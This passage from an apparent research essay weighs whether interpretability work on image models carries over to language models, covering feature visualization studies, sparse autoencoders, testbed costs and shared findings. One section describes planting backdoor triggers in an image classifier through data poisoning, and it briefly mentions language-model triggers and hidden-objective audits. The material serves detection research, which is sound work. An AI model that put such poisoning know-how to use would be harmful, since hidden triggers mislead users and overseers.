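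According to the theorem, this holds in general. Nobody can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than they would get by always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation. Nor can they guarantee that they will correctly tell which of the two a new picture's activation is closer to. Assuming that f is a neural network doesn't help. All three kinds of prediction can be guaranteed only for functions as simple as a constant or a straight line in one variable.

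The theorem is about what can be guaranteed. It shows that the extremes are misleading for some units, but not that trained networks contain many such units. Borowski and colleagues' participants did predict better than chance, but the test photographs came from the ends of the range, which are what visualizations show. We would expect the sharp drop at the 99th percentile if the extremes reveal little about the middle.

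### What the critics leave standing

Defenders of the circuit work can reply that nobody should have relied on single pictures. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. The case for the curve detectors also rested on controlled inputs and on the weights. The theorem doesn't apply to that evidence, because it assumes that people know only the extremes. The feather-and-doughnut unit wouldn't fool anyone who read its weights either, because they connect it to the doughnut unit, the feather unit and the classifier.

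Geirhos and colleagues agree with much of this. They call feature visualization useful, but recommend it for exploring rather than confirming, and suggest combining it with other methods, including photographs from the dataset. They add that even this combination may be unreliable, because people can manipulate which photographs activate a unit most. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly requires that people be able to understand an explanation of a vision transformer, test it in controlled experiments, and use it to change the model's behaviour precisely.

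The reply is right, but accepting it means giving up the hope of checking features at a glance. Controlled experiments take time, and few units have been studied nearly as thoroughly as the curve family. For the rest, researchers still have mostly pictures, which did badly in these tests.

Using images helped researchers discover these failures. Participants can compare twenty pictures in a few seconds, but not twenty paragraphs, and an experimenter can cover part of a photograph with a square without changing the rest. But the BERT study found a similar illusion in text, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that their randomisation tests work for any explanation method. None of these experiments compares images with text on the same task. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel left extending their score to language models for future work.

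### Better pictures and sparse autoencoders

The forced-choice studies had two limits that later work tried to remove. Most of their optimised pictures came from variants of one 2017 method, and they tested only single units. Under superposition, a unit may be hard to interpret simply because it is the wrong thing to study.

Better visualizations seem to help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar prediction task with a newer visualization method called MACO. Participants did significantly better with MACO than with the 2017 method, which this time didn't significantly beat the control condition. So the poor results of 2020 and 2021 were partly due to the old method. But the experiment didn't compare MACO with photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO would beat them. The vision transformer was harder to interpret than the two convolutional networks, in line with the 2023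 result.

SAEs address the other limit, but the evidence is mixed. In the first comparison, which was exploratory, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used their software and found no systematic difference between a network's own units and SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a score for how specifically a feature responds to one kind of thing, and checks it by asking crowdworkers 1,000 questions. They agreed with the score's ranking of two features 93.5% of the time when the scores were far apart, but only 55.7% of the time, barely above chance, when the scores were nearly the same.

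That makes the score a fair stand-in for human judgment, but the reliability of human judgment was itself in doubt. The untrained SAE that Klotz and colleagues tested shows how little similar-looking pictures prove. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies Adebayo's idea to SAEs, comparing SAEs trained on CLIP with SAEs whose weights are random. It examines photographs from four levels of activation to avoid looking only at extremes. In two of the four layers, some trained features were clearer than the random ones. In the other two, many stayed ambiguous, and the contrast with random SAEs wasn't always sharp.

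*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses SAE features for a new human study and criticises the 2023 forced-choice comparison for relying on single units, many of which are polysemantic. It also points out that participants can choose by elimination. If one photograph is clearly wrong, they can pick the other without understanding the unit. This works more often for some networks than for others, so the score participants can reach without understanding isn't 50% for every network, and a score of 80% may reflect different levels of understanding. These criticisms weaken the 2023 ranking of networks, but they don't show that scale makes networks readable, and the titles of both studies imply that it doesn't.

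Other recent work still measures how clear pictures look. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models judged visualizations of 100 randomly chosen SAE features without knowing which method had made them. They described what each set of four pictures had in common and rated the set's clarity from 1 to 4. A new method, EnergyDPS, scored higher than MACO and one other method. Blinding the raters removes one source of bias, but pictures can be clear, as the doughnut pictures were, and still lead all six raters to agree on a description that is wrong about the network.

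Changing a feature and watching what the model does is a better test than having raters look at pictures. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that manipulating SAE features inside image generators could steer the content of the generated images. This shows that the features affect the output, which even clear pictures can't establish.

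## Whether image models are cheaper places to test methods

Clear pictures can mislead people about a network, so interpretability methods need tests that don't depend on how convincing the results look. Researchers test a method this way by running it on a testbed where they can score its results. Even someone who distrusts visual explanations might want to keep working on image models if methods take fewer resources to try there and are easier to score.

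### What a testbed has to provide

Developing a method means running it hundreds of times with small changes, so each run on a testbed has to take little compute. The testbed also needs a known answer so that researchers can tell whether a change helped. And it has to resemble the systems people worry about closely enough that a method's success on the testbed is evidence that it will work on those systems.

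It is hard to find a test model that is both realistic and fully understood. A researcher can write a ten-neuron network by hand and know exactly how it works, but almost any method will explain it correctly. Leading chatbots are far more realistic, but nobody knows what a correct explanation of one would look like. Researchers often compromise by building a known answer into a model, for example by training it to misbehave in a way they chose. However, a flaw introduced this way may be easier to find than one that arose on its own.

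A score also means little without a baseline. Joseph (2024) urged alignment researchers to work on vision interpretability and released software for it in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. One commenter replied that a useful method can usually outperform existing methods at some specific task, at least in testbeds, and that mechanistic interpretability "basically never" does. The baselines should include crude methods, such as the edge detector that Adebayo and colleagues compared with saliency maps.

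### How much smaller image models are

Another commenter on Joseph's post argued for more work on image models, particularly those that generate or compress pictures. The commenter reasoned that an image generator is far smaller than a language model that is about equally impressive at its own task, so there is less to explain. It is also closer to the toy models that researchers can already understand. The commenter's example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that does many things about as well as a person but is tiny next to a large language model.

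The size of the difference depends on which models one compares. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained an SAE on part of the image generator SDXL-Turbo. Its post on that work, *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, gives the generator's size as 3.5 billion parameters. Qwen-Image, which Simon Willison covered on his blog when it came out in August 2025, has 20 billion.

| Network | What it does | Parameters |
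|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 (2014) | labels photographs | about 7 million |
| CLIP's vision transformer, base size (2021) | matches photographs with captions | about 87 million |
| RoBERTa base (2019) | reads text | 125 million |
| Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | chats | 0.6 billion |
| SDXL-Turbo (2023) | generates images | 3.5 billion |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | generates images | 20 billion |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | chats | 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active for each token |

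Alibaba released the language model Qwen3-235B and the image generator Qwen-Image within a few months of each other. The language model has about 12 times as many parameters, but it uses only 22 billion of them for any one token, roughly as many as Qwen-Image has in total. Qwen3-235B has more than 30,000 times as many parameters as InceptionV1, but that comparison is less fair because the two models are not equally impressive.

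The commenter was right that image generators are smaller, but they are catching up in size. Qwen-Image is almost six times as large as SDXL-Turbo. Language models have also become more capable at small sizes. Qwen3-0.6B has about a sixth of SDXL-Turbo's parameters, yet it can hold a conversation and write out its reasoning before it answers. It makes many mistakes that a large chatbot wouldn't, so image models still offer better quality for their size. But anyone who just needs a model that takes little compute to run can find one that works with text.

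Training SAEs on images also seemed to take less data. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, said he was surprised that one image SAE had worked with only a million datapoints. He and his colleagues used a thousand times as many, even for small language models.

A datapoint isn't a unit of cost, however. Suppose that each datapoint was one photograph for the image SAE and one token for the language SAE. At 196 patches per photograph, a vision transformer has to process 196 million patches to read a million photographs, against a billion tokens of text. A network needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each patch or token. If both models have 100 million parameters, the cost of running them is

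images: 2 × 10⁸ × 1.96 × 10⁸ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁶ operations

text: 2 × 10⁸ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

The thousandfold difference has shrunk to a factor of five. A graphics processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about seven minutes for the images and 33 minutes for the text. Training the SAE takes additional compute, and an SAE of the same size takes a thousand times more for text than for images. But with a layer of 768 neurons and a dictionary eight times as large, training adds only about ten minutes to the text job, so either job would take less than an hour.

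Saving compute becomes important only with large models. Such a processor would take about five days to run Qwen3-235B on the same billion tokens, and the model is too big to fit on one. This is a reason to use small models, but they can process either images or text.

Conmy's surprise is also weak evidence that the cheap SAE was good. He called its features very abstract but said this judgment was subjective. He thought only one result could not be dismissed as cherry-picked, an image-guessing game that the SAE's author had included as an extra.

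### Models with a known right output

The commenter who favoured image models had a second argument that doesn't depend on size, which is that people know exactly what some of these models should output.

One example is the image autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds it. (Sparse autoencoders rebuild another network's activations instead.) The ideal output is the original picture. Image autoencoders are also used in practice. *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) explains that most current image generators produce a compressed version of a picture, which an autoencoder then turns into the finished image.

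Another example is a network that has learned a single three-dimensional scene. Given a position in the scene, it returns what is there, such as the colour. Researchers can build the scene in 3D modelling software and train the network on pictures rendered from it. They can then look up the right answer for any position in the 3D model.

Language models have no single correct answer to check each prediction against. After "She put the keys in her", a good model gives high probabilities to "pocket" and "bag", but nobody knows whether "pocket" should get 30% or 35%. If a researcher removes part of the network and the probability drops from 35% to 30%, she can't tell whether this prediction got better or worse. She can measure whether predictions get worse on average over many texts, but for a single sentence she can say only that some part makes a word more likely and that this seems sensible.

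The advantage is real but smaller than it sounds. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, into 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. It can't restore every pixel, but its designers only needed it to keep what matters to a viewer. People therefore have to decide which errors are acceptable, and knowing the ideal output isn't enough to decide that.

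More importantly, someone can know the right output without knowing the mechanism. Anyone can check that 17 × 23 is 391 without knowing how a calculator's chip computes it. *Some notes on the mathematics of toy autoencoding problems* analyses one of the simplest cases, small networks trained on hand-made data to reproduce their input, and even these involve non-trivial mathematics.

Knowing the correct output helps a researcher tell whether a part of the network is working correctly or making errors, but most questions about mechanism don't require it. To find out what a part does, a researcher can remove it and compare the network's output before and after. This works as well for a list of probabilities as for a picture.

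The commenter concedes that none of this is unique to images, since people also build autoencoders for text. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* describes one from 2021, AUTOBOT, which uses RoBERTa to compress a sentence into 768 numbers and a small transformer to rebuild the sentence from them. Researchers can also make the ideal probabilities known by writing a simple grammar and training a model on text generated from it. The remaining argument for vision is that researchers don't have to build anything special. They can study autoencoders that people already use, so they get a known output without giving up realism.

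### Twelve planted triggers

The best direct test of interpretability tools on an image model used another kind of known answer, flaws that the researchers had planted themselves. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) put trojans, also called backdoors, into an image classifier and scored tools on whether they helped people find them. A trojan makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever the input contains a particular trigger.

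The team planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, four of each type:

- A patch trojan responds to a small picture pasted into the photograph. With a smiley emoji in it, almost any photograph became a "bullfrog".
- A style trojan responds to the look of the whole photograph. A ladle redrawn in the texture of wood grain became a "capuchin", a kind of monkey.
- A natural-feature trojan responds to an ordinary object that is already in the photograph. If there was a fork in it, the network tended to answer "cicada".

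The team planted the trojans by training the network further on data that included a few altered examples. For each patch or style trojan, they added the trigger to one training picture in 3,000 and changed its label. For each natural-feature trojan, they changed only the labels, on about one training picture in 1,500, choosing pictures that already showed the object. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. Patch and style triggers produced the planted answer 82% to 100% of the time, while natural ones did so only 31% to 43% of the time.

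Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency tools on an easy task. They gave each tool pictures that already contained a patch trigger and measured how well the pixels it marked matched the patch's position. Most did little or no better than an edge detector.

The harder task was to discover triggers without any pictures that contained them. The team used seven existing methods that generate pictures and two of their own. Each method produced 100 pictures per trojan, and the team kept the ten that scored best on that method's own measure. They showed these to people along with eight possible triggers and asked which one was real. The survey had 1,000 participants, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw pictures from all nine. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

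No single method got people above 50%. Showing the results of all nine methods together worked best, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods revealed the style triggers.

The three most successful methods came from research on how to fool neural networks. One existing method adjusts the internal activations of an image generator until the picture it makes, when pasted into other photographs, causes the classifier to give the wrong answer. One of the team's own methods instead retrains the generator to produce many such pictures. The team's other method, SNAFUE, searches for real photographs that the classifier represents similarly to the artificial pictures, then keeps those that fool it most reliably.

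Feature visualization did worse, at least in its most common form. Visualizing the output unit for the planted answer helped more than visualizing ten neurons inside the network that strongly influenced that unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that single neurons add distracting features mostly unrelated to it. That is a problem for anyone hoping to find a flaw by examining a network one neuron at a time.

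This was a good use of a testbed because the methods got very different scores, and some that had produced attractive pictures helped little. The benchmark was also cheap, since the experiments never needed several graphics processors in parallel. Much of the effort went into the human participants. The team tried to replace them with CLIP, but it did worse than people on the survey questions.

The task was probably easier than a real audit, which makes the low scores look even worse. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly. A real auditor also doesn't get a list of eight options that includes the right one. Casper and colleagues are more cautious about the results. Because they tested only 12 trojans and used one survey format, they don't think failure is clearly strong evidence that a tool has no value.

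The benchmark can't score everything that interpretability researchers care about. Because the trigger is planted, they know which input causes the misbehaviour, but not how the network gets from a fork to "cicada". A method that described the whole circuit wrongly could still get full marks for finding the fork.

### The same tests with text

Researchers can plant a trigger in a language model just as easily, for example by training it to give bad advice whenever a question mentions a certain town. Casper and colleagues themselves called for similar work on language. Testing on images is therefore justified only if image models make better testbeds than language models do.

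The simplest alternative to an image model is a small language model. Toy models exist for both. Joseph's project released nine tiny vision transformers, most with one to four layers, as counterparts to the one-layer language models that researchers already used. At around 100 million parameters, an image model does its task well, while a language model writes poorly. But the language model has the same kind of input and output as the systems people worry about. Which advantage matters more depends on why large language models are hard to understand. If the difficulty comes from how much they have learned, a competent image model may be better preparation. If it comes from following instructions, making plans or hiding information, an image classifier has nothing comparable to study.

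Small language models are also imperfect stand-ins for large ones. When researchers replace part of a model with a simplified version, as with SAEs, they often measure the damage by how far the model's output probabilities move. According to a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, the same change probably means that far more internal structure has been lost in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. A method could therefore score equally well on a small model and a large one while missing much more of the large one.

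Researchers who need a network with a known mechanism can compile one. Tracr, a tool from 2023, converts a short human-written program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The hand-written curve circuit gave vision researchers something similar, but only for one small part of a network, while with Tracr the mechanism of the whole network is known. Tracr's weakness is that its weights are not trained, so they are tidier than those of a real model. InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, reduces this problem by training small transformers to follow a circuit that its designers chose in advance. It then scores circuit-discovery methods on how well they recover that circuit.

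These networks process short sequences of symbols and, like InceptionV1, don't understand language. A method that works on them has passed a test of correctness but may still fail on a real chatbot. But for testing methods meant to find circuits in transformers, they cost less to use than any natural image model, and their circuits are better known.

The most realistic alternative is a capable language model trained to pursue a hidden objective. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained one and asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This test was far closer to what alignment researchers want interpretability to do than picking a fork from a list of eight options. It also cost more, and it was harder to tell which tool led to the success,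 since a team that searches the training data may not need to look inside the model at all.

As of 2026, low cost alone is a poor reason to test methods on images. Text experiments exist for every budget, from toy transformers to audits of capable systems, and for most of them the researcher's time costs more than the computing. Images still have an advantage when people have to judge many outputs quickly, or when a method needs inputs that can change by tiny amounts.

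### What success on a classifier predicts

An easy test is better at ruling methods out than at confirming them. Suppose researchers have 100 candidate methods, of which 20 would work on a dangerous language model, and a test on an image classifier passes 90% of those 20 and 30% of the other 80. Then 18 methods that would work pass, along with 24 that wouldn't, so passing the test raises a method's chance of working from 20% to 43%. Of the 58 methods that fail, only 2 would work, or about 3%.

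These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If good and bad methods passed the image test at the same rate, we would learn nothing from it. This could happen if methods succeed on images for reasons specific to images. The best methods in Casper and colleagues' survey relied on an image generator to produce natural-looking triggers, so we can't infer from their success whether a similar method would find a trigger phrase in text. Failures may also be specific to images, since a tool that can't detect a wood-grain texture might still detect a suspicious word.

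A test on an image model should be compared with a test on a small language model that costs about the same. The small language model is the better filter if it passes fewer bad methods or more good ones, and its similarity to the large language models of interest is a reason to expect that. Researchers could check by planting comparable triggers in an image classifier and in small and large language models, running every method that works on both kinds of data, and comparing how the methods rank on each model. If the ranking on the classifier predicted the ranking on the large language model as well as the ranking on the small one did, the classifier would be a reasonable substitute for the small language model.

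## Whether lessons from image models carry over to language models

Ideas and discoveries from image models, like methods tested on them, help people who study language models only if they carry over. A claim transfers from image models to language models if learning that it is true of image models makes it more likely to be true of language models:

P(true of language models | true of image models) > P(true of language models | false of image models)

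Whether transfer justifies more work on images depends both on how similar the networks are and on what researchers would have done without the image work. If people who study language models would have found the same thing a month later, the image work saved them only a month. If two groups discover the same thing independently, that suggests their networks are alike, but not that either group needed the other.

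A concept, a method or a particular finding may transfer from image models to language models. A concept, such as superposition or the circuit, guides what researchers look for, and it transfers if it leads to true predictions about language models. A method, such as the sparse autoencoder (SAE), transfers if it gives correct answers about language models. A finding about certain networks transfers if language models have the same property. A model that reads only text can't have curve detectors, but it might divide some other range of values among a family of features, as curve detectors divide angles.

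### Which way the ideas went

| Case | Kind | Direction | Would language researchers have found it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with several meanings, and superposition | concept | images to toy networks to language | probably, but perhaps later |
| Feature visualization | method | images to language, with little success | it hardly works there |
| SAEs | method | mostly language to images | they did |
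| Automatic circuit discovery | method | language to images | they did |
| Tokens with unusually large activations | finding | both, independently | they did |
| Families of features that divide up a range | finding | images first, later language | probably |

Vision research probably influenced language research most through polysemantic neurons. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits the observation of such neurons to a 2016 paper on image networks by Nguyen and others. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described the cat-and-car neuron and suggested that superposition causes such mixtures. Elhage and colleagues then reproduced superposition in toy networks that processed neither images nor text, and language researchers built SAEs to undo it.

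But Fel and colleagues also cite a 2018 paper about words, by Arora and others, for the idea of superposition. Programs that learn from text can represent each word as a list of numbers. Arora and others found that the list for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of one list per meaning, and that a sparse code could recover the meanings. So language researchers already had a version of the problem and its remedy. They would probably have found superposition in neurons without InceptionV1. It might have taken longer, because a neuron that responds to cats and cars is easier to notice than one that responds to three kinds of sentence.

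Feature visualization has had little success with text. Suppose a researcher wants to find the ten-token text that most activates a neuron, in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are about 10⁴⁷ candidates, so she can't try them all. She also can't adjust a text in tiny steps, as she could a picture. If she optimises the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, the result usually doesn't match any real text, and rounding it to the nearest tokens can lose the activation. Researchers have found ways to search for such texts, but they mostly read real texts that activate a feature. This may not matter much, since people learned more from photographs than from optimised pictures in Borowski and colleagues' experiments.

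Researchers developed SAEs as an interpretability tool largely on language models before Gorton applied them to the image model InceptionV1 in 2024. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* that the progress with SAEs on language has yet to carry over effectively to images, mainly because image features are hard to label. A feature that activates on dogs might represent dogs, one breed, or something the dogs are doing. This difficulty counts against the view that image features are easier to check than text features.

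Kravets and colleagues got around the problem by reusing labels from text. They connected an image network to a language model and trained only the connection, penalising it whenever an SAE trained on text couldn't reconstruct the signals from the picture. The text features that these signals activated most then matched something in the picture about three times as often. Since the training pushed for this match, the result doesn't show that image networks and language models come to represent things alike on their own.

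The concept of a circuit moved from vision models to language models and back. In work on InceptionV1, a circuit meant a group of neurons and their weights. Researchers studying language models redefined it as a set of connections between larger parts of a transformer and automated the search for circuits. Żukowska and colleagues then brought this version to vision transformers. They report that earlier researchers had developed and tested the automatic methods only on language models.

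An experimenter can change one token in a sentence, but a zebra covers many patches of an image, so to adapt the method the team had to paint over the whole animal. They also changed how they treated attention heads, which are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They merged the inputs of all the heads in a layer, which divided the number of connections to test by roughly the number of heads per layer. Their circuits had up to ten times fewer connections than those from earlier methods. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, another 2026 paper, similarly adapts a tracing method from language models to models that combine images and text.

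In recent years, interpretability methods have mostly moved from language models to image models. This is weak evidence against image models being the better place to develop methods. Far more people work on language models, so most methods would start there even if image models were somewhat better for the purpose.

### The same discovery twice

Researchers studying image models and language models sometimes arrive at the same finding independently. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that vision transformers give a few image patches activation vectors of unusually large norm, or length. These patches mostly lie in uninformative background, such as empty sky, and the network reuses them for internal computations. When the team added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input, the network used those instead, and its attention maps, which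 show how heavily it weights each patch, became much smoother.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) compares these patches with "attention sinks", tokens of large norm to which language models give far more attention than seems useful. Xiao and others' paper on attention sinks first appeared in September 2023, the same month as Darcet's, so language researchers didn't need the vision result to find them.

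The similarity between registers and attention sinks may also be only partial. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention, and sinks are usually explained as a harmless place for that attention to go when the head's function isn't needed. Registers seem to hold more information. In the image model that Fel and colleagues studied, hundreds of features activated only on registers, and the ones they inspected responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. A researcher who knew about registers might have guessed that language models have something similar, but could easily have been wrong about its function.

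### From curves to line breaks

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in October 2025 by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, cites the curve detectors in a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains, work out how many it allows, and determine whether the next word fits. If a 50-character line already contains 42 characters and the next word needs ten, the model should start a new line.

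The team found ten features that track the number of characters so far. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. They call these features "quite analogous" to curve detectors, because each feature in both families covers part of a range and overlaps with its neighbours.

They also looked at the model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150. These form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. The curve bends back and forth, which keeps 150 counts distinct in so few dimensions. As a result, when two counts get further apart, their similarity falls below zero, rises above it and falls again, which the team calls "ringing". They confirmed that the model uses this curve by replacing its activations with the average for a different count, which changed whether it predicted a line break.

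Gurnee and colleagues draw on the curve detectors mainly for comparison. They mention that Olah had predicted similar ripples, that Gorton then observed them in InceptionV1's curve features, and that one of the earliest sightings was in GPT-2, a language model. Their own investigation did not require InceptionV1. They report that they first looked for a single direction that tracked the count, which went badly, and that they made progress after using a dictionary of features, learned from the language model, to work out what to look for.

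The influence may have been less direct. The team measured how each feature responded as they varied the input, much as the earlier team had done with drawn arcs, and Olah was an author of both papers. But researchers who move from images to language bring their old ideas with them, so this case is better evidence that the old vision work was useful than that new vision work would be.

The study also shows that text allows controlled inputs. The team removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and added new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. They knew each character count as exactly as the earlier team knew the angle of a drawn arc.

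Curved arrangements like this one appear in many kinds of network. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* lists examples from language, image and genomic models, including colours that lie on smooth surfaces in image models. These curved arrangements also make SAEs harder to interpret. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which examines a language model as well as artificial data, finds that SAE features divide some stretches of a curve more finely than necessary and cover others several times over. Gurnee and colleagues got more consistent results, with dictionaries of different sizes dividing the character counts in much the same way.

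### Superposition and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "toaster" when it still looks like a cat. Researchers don't agree on why this happens. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more vulnerable as superposition increased, but hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied this question in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

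They blame the overlap between features. If an attacker raises other features by small amounts δ, and these overlap with the target feature by small amounts ε, the target receives a false signal of

δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + δ₃ε₃ + …

Suppose the toaster feature overlaps with 40 others by 0.05 each, and the attacker raises each of those by 0.1. Each one adds only 0.005 to the toaster feature, but together they add 0.2 without anything in the picture looking more like a toaster. On ordinary pictures few features are active at once, so the network can learn to ignore weak false signals. An attacker picks features whose false signals add up, and can do the same in each layer.

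Gorton and Lewis tested this on 30 toy networks that compress 100 invented features into 20 numbers and rebuild them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time, because rarer features lead to more superposition. They then changed each input by up to 10% of the average input size, in the direction that seemed to do the most damage. Networks that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a dip where networks stored features as pairs of opposites. The correlation was about 0.99 with the attack Elhage and colleagues had used.

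Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse by training new networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, which made the networks more robust. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, but were often even more robust than expected from this reduction. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

For a realistic test, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18, an image classifier. Its true features are unknown, so they couldn't count how many it stores per dimension. Instead, they took copies that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial attacks of different strengths, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on each, and compared how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations. For a given number of active features, the SAEs made smaller errors on the more robust copies, as expected if those copies used less superposition.

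Attacked pictures also activated more SAE features. In the last layer measured, the average rose from 126 on clean pictures to 351 under an attack that adjusts the picture in many steps. A simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128.

The evidence from ResNet18 is suggestive at best. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another reason why the SAEs' errors would fall, but a robust network may simply ignore fine detail. Its activations may then vary in fewer directions and be easier to rebuild, even if its remaining features overlap as much as before. An attack that distorts the activations might also switch on extra SAE features regardless of what made the network vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition directly in a real network, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes only from toy networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference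 Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the same connection using toy models and public datasets.

This is still a good example of how image models can serve as a testbed for concepts. The size of an attack on a picture is easy to measure, and other researchers had already published classifiers trained to resist attacks of several strengths. However, Gorton and Lewis didn't test language models, and the explanation might not carry over. Someone who types a prompt has to choose whole tokens and can't raise 40 features by exactly 0.1 each. With enough tokens to choose from, an attacker might achieve the same effect, but that would need to be tested. If the explanation did carry over, training a language model to resist malicious prompts should also make it easier to interpret, although the model would have room for fewer features.

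### Are features independent directions?

People who accept superposition usually also accept the more specific linear representation hypothesis, which is that each activation is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions from a large set. SAEs are designed to find sums of this kind. Fel and colleagues started from this hypothesis when they studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, and came to doubt it.

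Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,000 dictionary entries on a 768-dimensional layer of DINOv2, using 1.4 million photographs. The SAE could use at most eight entries per token, and it captured more than 88% of the variance in the activations. The researchers call the entries "concepts" and examined which ones matter when DINOv2's output is used to name objects, outline them or estimate distances.

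The concepts most important for naming an object often included one that activated everywhere except on the object. A "rabbit elsewhere" concept, for example, covers the grass around the rabbit but disappears when the rabbit is removed from the picture. Someone looking at a heat map would conclude that the network recognises rabbits by their background. The team discovered what the concept responds to only by removing things from the picture.

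The concepts for outlining objects all followed contours. Those for distance fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture detail. The team told these groups apart by altering photographs, for example blurring away the shadows.

The directions themselves didn't fit the hypothesis well:

- Many directions overlapped more than random ones would, and concepts useful for the same task were especially similar.
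- Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as white shirts and black shirts.
- Three concepts were active on the whole dataset and encoded a patch's position, so the code wasn't entirely sparse.
- Within one photograph, the patches' activations varied smoothly and in few dimensions, even after the team removed the information about position.

How often two concepts occur together correlated only weakly (0.28) with how similar their directions were, so co-occurrence seems to explain little of the overlap.

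Fel and colleagues propose a different picture, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which a token is a sum of several mixtures. A patch of rabbit fur might be mostly "rabbit" among animals, mostly "brown" among colours and mostly "fluffy" among textures. In symbols, each mixture has the form

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … , with every z at least 0 and z₁ + z₂ + … = 1

where the a's are landmarks, such as a typical rabbit and a typical fox. The weights can't exceed 1, so a patch can't be more than fully rabbit. Along a direction, by contrast, a feature can grow without limit. The difference would matter to anyone who wants to steer a model by strengthening a feature, because pushing past the landmark would produce activations that the model never has otherwise.

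Part of the argument is mathematical and also applies to attention in language models. An attention head transforms its inputs and outputs their weighted average, with weights that add up to 1, so its output is a mixture of this kind. An attention layer adds up the outputs of several heads, giving a sum of mixtures. But a transformer layer also contains ordinary neurons and passes its input along unchanged, and the proof doesn't show that mixtures still describe the activations well once these are included.

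The experiments are weaker evidence, as Fel and colleagues say. They could rebuild the patches of a photograph from only ten landmarks about as well as the SAE could, but those landmarks were specific to that photograph, while the SAE used the same dictionary for every photograph. DINOv2's training may also favour mixtures because it compares pictures and patches with large sets of learned prototypes, and most language models aren't trained that way.

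If the hypothesis is right, methods that look at one layer at a time can't identify which mixtures a network uses, because different sets of mixtures can produce the same activations. Researchers would also have to use attention weights and earlier layers. The same would be true for language models if they represent things this way. Language researchers also had their own reasons for doubt. In the same month, Gurnee and colleagues published their finding that a language model represents character counts along a curve, which they had made without relying on DINOv2.

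### What could block transfer

Methods such as feature visualization have already proved hard to carry over to language models, because images are continuous inputs and tokens are discrete. We may also learn little about prompt attacks from attacks on images. The difference affects concepts less, because a language model's activations are continuous once the tokens have entered the network.

Language models also differ from classifiers in that they produce text one token at a time, using the text so far to choose each token, while a classifier gives a single answer. Some of a language model's features therefore concern what it is about to write. In the line-break study, one feature promoted the word "aluminum" and another promoted a line break when the next word wouldn't fit. Because a classifier has no later step to prepare for, lessons about how networks recognise things should transfer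 better than lessons about how they plan or deceive.

Attention in most vision transformers lets every patch receive information from every other patch, whereas a token in most chatbots can receive information only from the tokens before it. A "rabbit elsewhere" concept can therefore appear on every patch around the rabbit, but in a chatbot it could appear only after the word "rabbit". The same difference may explain why language models often use the first token as an attention sink, since every later token can attend to it, while vision transformers use background patches in varying positions.

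InceptionV1 is even further from language models, because it has no attention. But researchers don't need images to find out whether a lesson depends on the architecture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that researchers have adapted several techniques from transformers to other kinds of text model, and to models that combine images and text, "with varying success".

### A fair test

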